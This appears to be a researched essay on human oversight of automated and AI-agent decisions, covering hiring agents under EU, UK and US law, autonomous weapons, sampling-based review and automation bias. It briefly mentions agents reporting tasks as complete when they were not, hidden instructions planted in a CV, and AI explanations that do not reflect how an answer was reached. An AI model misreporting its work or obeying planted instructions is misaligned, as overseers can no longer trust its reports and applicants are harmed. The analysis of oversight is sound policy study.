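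Several legal systems have moved towards a right to a human decision. In 1978, France barred judges from basing decisions about human conduct on automated personality profiles. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that a judge may not treat an algorithmic risk score as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

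The case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, shows the appeal of such a right. She failed an automated background check and was refused federal housing assistance, until one conscientious person looked into the result and found that the system had flagged her by mistake. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue more broadly that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted, and that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms may never be able to handle. They also find that humans often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, so their argument supports having a human make the decision more than having a human check the machine's.

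Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) discusses Taylor's case and rejects a general right to a human decision. His main reply is that one wrongful refusal is weak evidence about a system that decides thousands of cases. For high-volume predictions, he argues, machines often make fewer errors than people, and letting a human overrule them may add more errors than it removes. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives an example. If mostly wealthy parents appeal against their children's low grades, and human reviewers give in to them, the appeals will make the grades less accurate.

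Huq's best-known evidence comes from criminal sentencing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom to depart from them. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places. This is good evidence that discretion makes sentences less consistent, but it doesn't show that they became less accurate. If the guidelines were uniformly too harsh, some of the new variation may have been an improvement. Huq also cites more direct evidence about accuracy from studies of probation officers, which found that predictions of reoffending became less accurate when officers overrode a risk assessment tool.

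Huq also doubts that human decisions are more dignified. A welfare claimant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine their life and quickly rank them, and may prefer a machine. This seems right about some claimants, but it is a better argument for giving people a choice than for removing the human.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though Huq leaves most of the details to later work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses the idea and describes it as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

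Huq makes two exceptions. He would not use machines where there is no good measure of what they should predict, as critics say of teacher performance, or where the decision involves a moral judgement. He justifies the second exception on the technical ground that machine learning predicts outcomes and cannot settle moral questions. That fairly described the classifiers governments used in 2020. Language models can now produce long arguments about moral questions, so the exception needs a better justification.

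One possible reason to require a human is role-reversibility, the idea that a person who judges others should also be liable to judgment under the same laws. Software can't meet this condition because, unlike a human judge, it can't become a defendant. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, connects the argument to democracy and the rule of law. Because the argument doesn't depend on how good the machine is, it is a stronger reason to keep humans deciding guilt and punishment than any claim about what AI cannot do.

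Huq is more persuasive about decisions where nobody is being judged. In 2018, under community pressure, Flint, Michigan, dropped an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Humans then chose where to dig, and they found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Residents had good reason to distrust their officials, but they needed safe water, and having a human decide was at best a means of getting it.

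### Human judgement over the use of force

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, makes human judgement a requirement in its own right. Under the 2023 version, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a human to approve every shot. Under certain conditions, it permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The US government told United Nations weapons talks in 2018 that the appropriate level of judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander may exercise that judgement by deciding where, when and against what to activate the weapon.

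Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming missiles. The exemption makes sense given what a human would be there to do. Crootof and colleagues point out that an incoming missile isn't owed a human decision about whether to destroy it, and a person might well be too slow to stop it.

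When the target is a person, somebody has to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and answer for the decision. Better sensors and software may help with the first task, but they cannot be court-martialled for the decision. Huq makes a point much like Surden's, that removing humans from drone strikes could make strikes more frequent, and adds that there might be an obligation to keep a human role if it prevented this without seriously harming the war effort.

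The word "appropriate" gives officials a lot of room. Philosophers have tried to define "meaningful human control" more precisely, and Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain one influential version. It has two conditions:

- Tracking: the system would behave differently if the relevant people's reasons were different.
- Tracing: at least one person in the chain of design or operation understands what the system can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

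Baum and colleagues apply this to AI agents in general. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of a researcher's emails an hour. If she approves every action, she loses the benefit of having an agent, but if she only looks at summaries, she will notice some harms too late. They propose that she first set rules, limits and conditions under which the agent must consult her, then later inspect its records and revise the rules. She remains morally answerable for what it does even when she is not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions.

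Setting limits in advance and inspecting records afterwards is a promising replacement for many reviewer rules, but less reassuring for weapons. A commander who sets the limits in the morning doesn't know who will be in the street that afternoon, and inspecting the records won't help anyone the weapon has killed. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) considers meaningful human control alongside limits on a system's design and oversight throughout its life. That combination seems wiser than relying on advance instructions alone.

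The pressure to move faster is growing. In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). At a September hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If they are right, the likely result is empty compliance, in which an operator has full authority to say no but no time to work out whether to do so.

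Tan (2026) also argues for updating the definitions, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). Congress may step in too. The Arms Control Association reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on the subject (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

### The political argument in 2026

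On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office, he warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that covers human oversight, among other things.

Pope Leo XIV was more specific. He told AI scientists in October that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also said legal personhood for AI risks obscuring human responsibility. Burnham worries mainly about losing the ability to intervene, while the Pope worries partly about who answers for a decision, so they might want different people involved,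 or want them involved at different points.

Few prominent people openly favour handing much more decision-making to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car.

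That distinction matters for drafting, because someone can agree with every word of Burnham's speech and still let a driverless truck use beacons or let software file a bank's reports. The Pope's list is closer to a usable rule, and it covers most of the cases where a substitute seems impossible. But it leaves hard cases unsettled, such as a decision to stop someone's disability benefit, which can ruin their life and freedom even though it is not obviously about either.

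The table below applies the imaginary-substitute test to the nine roles. The roles come from Crootof and colleagues, and the other two columns are starting suggestions for drafters.

| What the human does | Possible substitutes | Where there may be no substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects errors | A more accurate system; independent testing; automatic cross-checks | Moral judgements with no agreed right answer |
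| Copes with emergencies | Automatic safe stop; backup system; remote operator | Emergencies where stopping is dangerous and no backup works |
| Gives reasons | Machine explanations that outsiders can test for accuracy | Decisions that a named official must justify in person, such as a criminal sentence |
| Respects the person affected | A chance to be heard, correct the data and contest the result | Trial by jury, and other cases where human judgement is itself the entitlement |
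| Bears responsibility | A company that the law makes answerable; compulsory insurance | Criminal guilt; a commander's personal duties under the law of war |
| Slows things down | Caps, fees and waiting periods | Probably none, if the new limit is strict enough |
| Shows that somebody has done something | Published test results and audits | None |
| Protects jobs | Retraining; income support; gradual introduction | Cases where the aim is to keep that particular work for people |
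| Connects people to the system | Better interfaces; help by telephone | People who cannot use the system alone; delivery of grave news |

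## Applying human-review rules to agents in EU, UK and US law

Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for a job and hands them to an AI agent. For each applicant, the agent reads the CV, looks up past employers, checks a professional licence, compares the results with the job description and asks another program for a suitability score. This takes about 300 tool calls (requests to other software, such as a search engine or a database). One applicant scores badly, and the agent sends her a rejection that no person has read.

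A recruiter who spent ten seconds on each of the agent's 300 tool calls for an applicant would need 50 minutes per applicant, or more than 400 hours for all 500. Spending five minutes on each applicant's result would take about 42 hours. Legal requirements vary by jurisdiction, but none of the rules below requires anyone to check all 300 calls. The last rule covers medical software rather than hiring and defines reviewability in unusual detail.

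| Rule | What a person reviews | Who | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(1)–(4) | The system's operation, and individual results where the risk justifies it | Trained people with authority to override the system | While the system is in use |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Each biometric match | At least two people, separately | Before anyone acts on the match |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The rejection | Someone with the authority and competence to change it | Before it takes effect or, under some exceptions, afterwards if the applicant asks |
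| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | The rejection | Someone acting for the employer | Usually afterwards, if the applicant asks |
| California's automated-decision rules | The system's output and other relevant information | Someone who can interpret the output and change the decision | Before the decision, if the employer wants to avoid the rules |
| US clinical software exemption | The basis for a recommendation | A health professional | Before relying on it, though the professional need not actually do so |

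### When the AI Act's oversight rules start

Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The Act's human oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Providers may assess some systems on the high-risk list and declare them harmless, but not systems that profile people, as the hiring agent does.

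These rules were due to cover hiring systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices.

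Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design later changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private employer could therefore keep using an agent that was on sale in November 2027 without ever having to follow the oversight rules. But providers update AI agents often, and an update will probably count as a significant change eventually.

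### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 binds the provider. The amending regulation changed its starting date but left its wording alone, as the European Commission's *Article 14* shows.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The hiring agent's provider might build a dashboard, alerts and a way to hold back a rejection. The paragraph does not require a person to watch at any particular moment.

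Under Article 14(2), the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. For a rejected applicant, the main risk is discrimination. A recruiter who checks only whether the agent picks productive employees is therefore not providing the oversight that Article 14 describes. Paragraph 2 is useful because few human-review rules state the reviewer's purpose.

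Under paragraph 3, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, such as a sudden fall in the number of older applicants who reach the interview stage.
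- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 62 is a probability or a rank.
- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state. Stopping the hiring agent halfway through a batch should not leave some applicants with rejections that nobody can trace.

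Point (d) may require the most work. In *Human oversight of AI systems*, published by In Principle, the Polish lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło argues that what it requires depends on whether the output can be undone. If it can, overseers may review selected cases afterwards, such as those that people challenge. Otherwise, somebody must be able to examine every case before the output takes effect. His example is software that monitors several thousand students during an exam and removes those flagged for suspected cheating. The removal cannot be undone, so a person should review each case first.

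An employer can withdraw a job rejection the next day, but not easily after somebody else has started the job. On Wojdyło's reading, the employer could either review each rejection before sending it or keep the job open long enough for applicants to challenge the result. The second option takes less work, but it relies on applicants suspecting a mistake, and a standard rejection email gives them little reason to.

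Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) are less strict. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, they think an irreversible action needs real-time intervention, such as a confirmation prompt, only if the risk assessment finds that the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable. This fits the words "appropriate and proportionate" better than Wojdyło's rule does, but it gives the provider a lot of control, because most providers of systems on the high-risk list will assess their own compliance without an outside inspector.

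Paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 14 that expressly requires people to approve each result. It covers remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces or other features with a database to identify them, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Software that only compares an interviewee's face with her own passport photo is exempt, so the hiring agent would not normally need this two-person check.

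The two-person requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is worrying because a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or deportation. Article 26 offers partial protection by barring police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a system that identifies people after the event, for instance from recorded footage.

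Even the two-person check can become a formality. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests that it may be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. Those logs would show that two people clicked "confirm", but not whether either compared the faces.

### What the employer has to do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, which start on the same dates. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. If the employer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must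 stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

Wojdyło points out that Article 26 describes the sort of person who should oversee the system but never plainly requires the deployer to have it overseen. On a literal reading, an employer that appoints nobody might not break any rule.

He rejects that reading, mainly because the provider's instructions must describe the oversight measures and the employer must follow the instructions. Article 27 also requires some deployers to describe how they oversee the system, which would make little sense if oversight were optional. He is probably right, but his main argument weakens if a careless provider leaves oversight out of the instructions. He proposes a single sentence requiring deployers to ensure that people effectively oversee the system while it is in use. Anyone drafting a reviewer rule can avoid the problem by stating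 in one sentence who owes the duty and what they must do.

### Making overseers aware of their own bias

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe Article 14(4)(b) is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias explicitly. It names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They found little in the legislative history to explain why it names only this bias. People can also trust software too little, even when it is more accurate than they are.

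The EU AI Act places the duty to address automation bias on the provider, who controls the screen design and instructions. But the bias occurs in the employer's office, and the employer controls workload, training and the time available for each case. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that employers share the duty because Article 26 requires them to give overseers training and support. This reading is sensible, though Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

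Laux and Ruschemeier think that adding a warning about automation bias to the manual would not be enough for a provider to comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because the article requires oversight to be effective. They admit that a breach would be hard to prove, because awareness of the bias is a state of mind and even careful people sometimes approve a wrong output. The most practical evidence would come from experts who examine the working conditions and the logs. If a recruiter approved 50 rejections four seconds apart, for example, an expert could reasonably conclude that she had not read them.

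Proving bias also requires knowing what the right decision was. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, a provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate (30%) is only 75% of the men's (40%), so the system has missed its target.

But one more interview for a woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer could reasonably decide that the process was fair. The provider's target doesn't bind the overseer, because EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed ratios. If she lets the result stand, it is hard to tell whether she used her judgement or just deferred to the machine.

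A provider worried about fines might also overcorrect by designing the agent to express doubt about good results, so that overseers overrule it more often. Applicants would then suffer from human errors instead. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including all the relevant biases. That would be more useful than a warning about one bias, but companies would have to work out what unsettled research requires of them.

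### Steps that no person sees

The mistake behind the rejection the recruiter is reviewing may have occurred 200 tool calls earlier. Nannini and colleagues say that Article 14's drafters had a relatively bounded system in mind. In newer designs, one agent divides the work among several others, whose intermediate outputs "are never individually presented to a human". This is a description of such systems, not an experimental result, but it fits the hiring agent well. If a sub-agent confuses the applicant with a namesake who lost her licence, the recruiter may see only "does not meet requirements".

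A reviewer cannot rely solely on an agent's summary of its own work. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the computer system showed they had not. The reviewer therefore also needs records that the surrounding software makes independently of the agent.

One proposal is to sort the agent's actions by risk. The agent could search a licence register without approval, but a recruiter would have to approve each rejection before it was sent. While a rejection awaited approval, the software would pause only the steps that depend on it, so the agent could continue with other applicants. The proposal also calls for limits enforced outside the AI model. If the agent has no access to the function that sends rejections, it cannot send one, even if an applicant has hidden instructions to the agent in a CV.

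Baum and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which people set rules before the agent starts and inspect its records later. They describe it as "arguably in line with" Article 14. Nannini and colleagues are unsure whether Article 14 allows oversight through later audits or would need amending first.

A draft European technical standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, should eventually help. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. In early 2026, prEN 18229-1 was still a confidential working draft and had not entered public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. The standards bodies aimed to finish it in the last quarter of 2026.

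The standard is hard to write because, according to Nannini and colleagues, nobody has a validated method for deciding whether oversight remains proportionate to risk across a long chain of actions. An international standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was also in draft, but it offers only guidance and assumes that a system presents separate outputs to a human reviewer.

### Is Article 14 incoherent?

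Article 14 can look incoherent when applied to agents, because it requires people to oversee systems whose main appeal is that they work without human involvement.

The usual reply is that Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to risk, not approval of every act. The text supports this. If paragraphs 1 to 4 already required a person to approve each result, the two-person check in paragraph 5 would only need to add a second person. Instead, paragraph 5 sets out the whole approval requirement, for one kind of system. Wojdyło finds no general duty to keep a human in the loop, and Nannini and colleagues agree that the Act does not always require intervention before a decision. So the charge of incoherence fails, at least in its general form.

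Proportionality can also make the duty stricter. Under paragraph 3, riskier and more autonomous agents need more oversight, and they are likely to be the hardest to oversee. Wojdyło warns companies not to use "appropriate" as an excuse for dropping a safeguard, and accepts that some systems may have to run more slowly. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. This would keep some products off the market, as safety laws often do, but it doesn't make the law incoherent.

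A better criticism is that Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives companies too little guidance on how much oversight is enough. One lawyer might tell an employer to read every job applicant's rejection before it goes out, another might recommend checking one in 20 afterwards, and both could cite the text. Article 14(4)(d) lets an overseer reverse any result, but this only helps if something draws her attention to the wrong ones. Article 14 contains no rule for sampling cases and no list of warning signs that should trigger a review, though the coming standard could supply both.

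### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR already applies, so the employer cannot wait until December 2027. The right in Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

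In guidelines revised in 2018, EU data protection regulators accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of job applications might need automated sifting to draw up a shortlist. An employer with 500 applications has a weaker case, since reviewing them by hand would take 42 hours, which is inconvenient but possible.

If no exception applies, a person must take a real part in the decision. The guidelines say that an employer cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's results without influencing them does not count as a reviewer.

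Courts have applied similar tests. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

The most important judgment for AI agents is *SCHUFA*, which the EU's Court of Justice issued in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. The agency argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision.

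The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the woman would lose Article 22's protection, because SCHUFA only produced a score, the lender had a human employee, and neither would be responsible for an automated decision. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to invoke it individually.

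If the recruiter nearly always follows the hiring agent's recommendation, the recommendation may therefore be the decision, even though she signs the rejection. Some of the agent's 300 tool calls might also be decisions. Suppose the agent asks an outside company for an applicant's "reliability score" and rejects anyone below 40. By the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, that company may have made an automated decision about the applicant. The court has not ruled on such a chain, but its concern about dividing responsibility applies at least as strongly when software also makes the final choice.

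Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that obeying the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with Article 22. An employer might train its overseers, warn them about automation bias and let them reverse any result, yet still make automated decisions if the overseers rarely depart from the agent's recommendations. The AI Act mainly regulates how companies design and organise oversight, while the test in *SCHUFA* is what determines the outcome. That test protects better against empty compliance, but a high rate of agreement does not prove that compliance is empty, because a careful reviewer would also usually accept an excellent agent's recommendations.

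Spain's data protection authority gave more practical advice in February 2026. According to Nannini and colleagues, it said that an agent should have human oversight if it does all three of the following: processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data, and takes autonomous action that affects people. The hiring agent reads CVs from strangers, handles private information and rejects applicants, so it appears to need oversight under this test. The test is useful because an employer can apply it before anything goes wrong.

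In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that the contract exception in Article 22 of the GDPR can apply even if a human could have made the decision. This would make it easier for an employer with 500 job applications to automate decisions about them.

### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but in February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. These define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

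A UK employer can now generally let an AI agent reject applicants without first finding an exception. The employer still needs a lawful basis for using applicants' data, and it must tell them about the decisions, let them comment and allow them to contest the result. It must also provide human intervention if an applicant asks, so a person may review a rejection after it is made, whereas previously human review came before most rejections.

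This saves work, but it protects only people who ask. An applicant who doesn't suspect that the agent confused her with someone else has little reason to complain. The change makes more sense where errors are obvious to the person affected, such as when a bank's software blocks a customer's payment.

Stricter limits still apply to decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or trade union membership. These decisions need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contractual or legal reason. Employers could trigger the limits without realising it, because CVs often contain sensitive details. If the agent considers an applicant's union work or a career gap for medical treatment, the looser rule may no longer apply.

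The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. It could set minimum review times or require reviewers to see the original application. It could also declare fairly weak reviews to be meaningful, so the effect of the reform will depend partly on later regulations.

### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed test. Its rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions about matters such as hiring. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. Technology falls outside the definition if there is human involvement, which requires a reviewer to:

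1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A recruiter who reads only the agent's score has not met the second condition if the applicant's CV contains relevant information, as it almost always will. The rule doesn't specify whether she must also look at what the tool calls returned. A reasonable interpretation is that she must check the few results that led to a rejection, because those are relevant to whether she should change it.

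California's definition has a weakness that Article 14 of the EU AI Act avoids. If a human is sufficiently involved in a decision, California's automated-decision rules do not apply, and the employer no longer has to give applicants the required notice or explain the technology's role. An employer can therefore avoid these duties by adding a reviewer, and has a reason to describe a hurried review as a thorough one. In the EU, the employer must tell applicants about a high-risk system even if the system only assists a human.

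Leaving out the reviewer may not add much burden either. An employer must normally let people opt out of automated decisions, but hiring systems are exempt if they only assess a person's ability to do the job, work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. The employer is also exempt if people can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision.

### Clinical software that a doctor can check

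US medical law also uses human review to decide which rules apply. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device, so it does not need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the software lets the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, and that its maker does not intend them to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify.

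A medical agent might search a patient's records and the research literature, make 300 tool calls and recommend a drug. To qualify for the exemption, its maker must make it possible for the doctor to check the agent's reasoning, but the doctor doesn't have to check it. FDA guidance recommends explaining in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well its maker has tested it. The FDA excludes software for time-critical decisions from the exemption because a doctor in an emergency may not have time to review the recommendation.

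If the agent orders the drug itself, the exemption doesn't apply because there is no recommendation for a doctor to review. The agent can still be legal, but its maker would have to satisfy the FDA's rules for medical devices, which can include evidence that the product is safe and effective. The law therefore lets makers choose between software that a professional can check and software that a regulator oversees. This is better than California's arrangement, where using a human reviewer can remove the automated-decision duties even if the system is almost impossible to check.

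Software can still qualify for the exemption even if a busy doctor accepts its recommendations without reading the explanation. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance to allow some software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. This is convenient, but a doctor who sees no alternatives has less to prompt them to reconsider the recommendation.

For an agent, it is hard to decide what "the basis" includes. A complete log of 300 tool calls would be accurate, but a doctor could not use it during a ten-minute appointment. A short explanation with links to the relevant test results and treatment guideline would be much easier to check. However, AI models can write persuasive explanations that do not reflect how they reached an answer. The doctor can verify that the cited evidence supports the drug, but may not notice that the agent overlooked an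 allergy recorded elsewhere in the file.

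## Measuring whether human review catches anything

If an AI agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each check takes 30 seconds, checking them all takes 16.7 hours, more than two people can do in eight-hour shifts without breaks. If a company has one reviewer and says that a human checks everything, either the checks are much quicker than 30 seconds or some of them never happen. An auditor can do this calculation before opening any files.

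Checking a random sample takes much less time. If a share p of the agent's actions is harmful, the chance that a sample of n actions contains at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.5% of an agent's actions are wrong, a random sample of 600 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong action. At 30 seconds each, the 600 checks take five hours. The total number of actions hardly affects this chance if it is much larger than the sample, so a reviewer could spread the checks over a month, doing 20 a day in ten minutes.

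But finding a harmful action doesn't necessarily prevent the harm. In a 30-day month this agent takes 60,000 actions, of which 300 are harmful. The sample will contain about three of them. The other 297 or so go ahead unreviewed, and the three in the sample also go ahead unless the agent waits for approval. Sampling works well for estimating how often an agent goes wrong, and it can be enough where someone can reverse the mistakes later, but it is poor protection against rare disasters. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 600 has only a 6% chance of including one.

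The reviewer may also look straight at a harmful action and approve it. If the reviewer recognises only a share d of harmful actions, the chance of catching at least one in the sample falls to

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

A reviewer who recognises half of the errors they see has a 78% chance of catching at least one, compared with 95% for a reviewer who recognises all of them. The detection rate d is the hardest of these numbers to obtain, because a staffing plan doesn't show it.

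### Rejections at 1.2 seconds each

Many US states require a company doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum saw internal records of these reviews at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. Cigna's PxDx system checks each billed test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for it. Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors used the system to reject more than 300,000 claims, and took an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 2,500 hours if each claim had taken 30 seconds.

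Former employees said the doctors signed the rejections in batches and saw no patient records, so more time per case would not have helped. Cigna Healthcare (2023) replied that PxDx is simple code-matching software rather than AI, that it covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that its denials make up less than 1% of the company's claims. It added that the review happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care. These points suggest the harm was limited, but they don't justify the doctor's signature. A doctor who sees no patient records adds nothing when the codes settle the claim, and lacks the information to decide when they don't.

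The figures show that the review had no substance, but they don't show how many rejections were wrong. Appeals are not much help in estimating that number, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who did appeal, a physician, had been refused payment for a $350 vitamin D test. He won seven months after the test, when an outside doctor read his records.

The case also supports Surden's point about limits that came from the cost of labour. Reviewing a small claim properly could cost more than paying it, so Cigna used to pay. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, it estimated that the change would lead it to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

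Courthouse News reported that a federal judge has let part of a class action against Cigna go ahead, partly because the company's own requirements call for a human doctor to evaluate whether care is needed. The case was still pending in August 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

### Reviewers who look and still miss the error

Researchers usually measure automation bias by planting errors in a machine's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when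 it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Experience helped, but even the experts got most of the misleading cases wrong. The exact percentages should not be applied to hospitals, because the study did not use a real product, and few hospitals would keep one that was wrong in 30% of cases.

Training people to use AI doesn't reliably make them catch its errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them could consult ChatGPT-4o's diagnoses for six written cases. The other half saw diagnoses with deliberate errors in three of the six, and scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from those three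 cases, scores on them were about 28 points lower. The course didn't stop the errors from lowering scores, but the trial can't show how much it helped because every doctor had taken it.

That trial also had no participants working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* includes that comparison in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below the baseline. Explanations don't seem to solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

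Before today's agents existed, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some stressed human discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green compared what the policies expected of people with research on what people do, and concluded that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight the policies call for.

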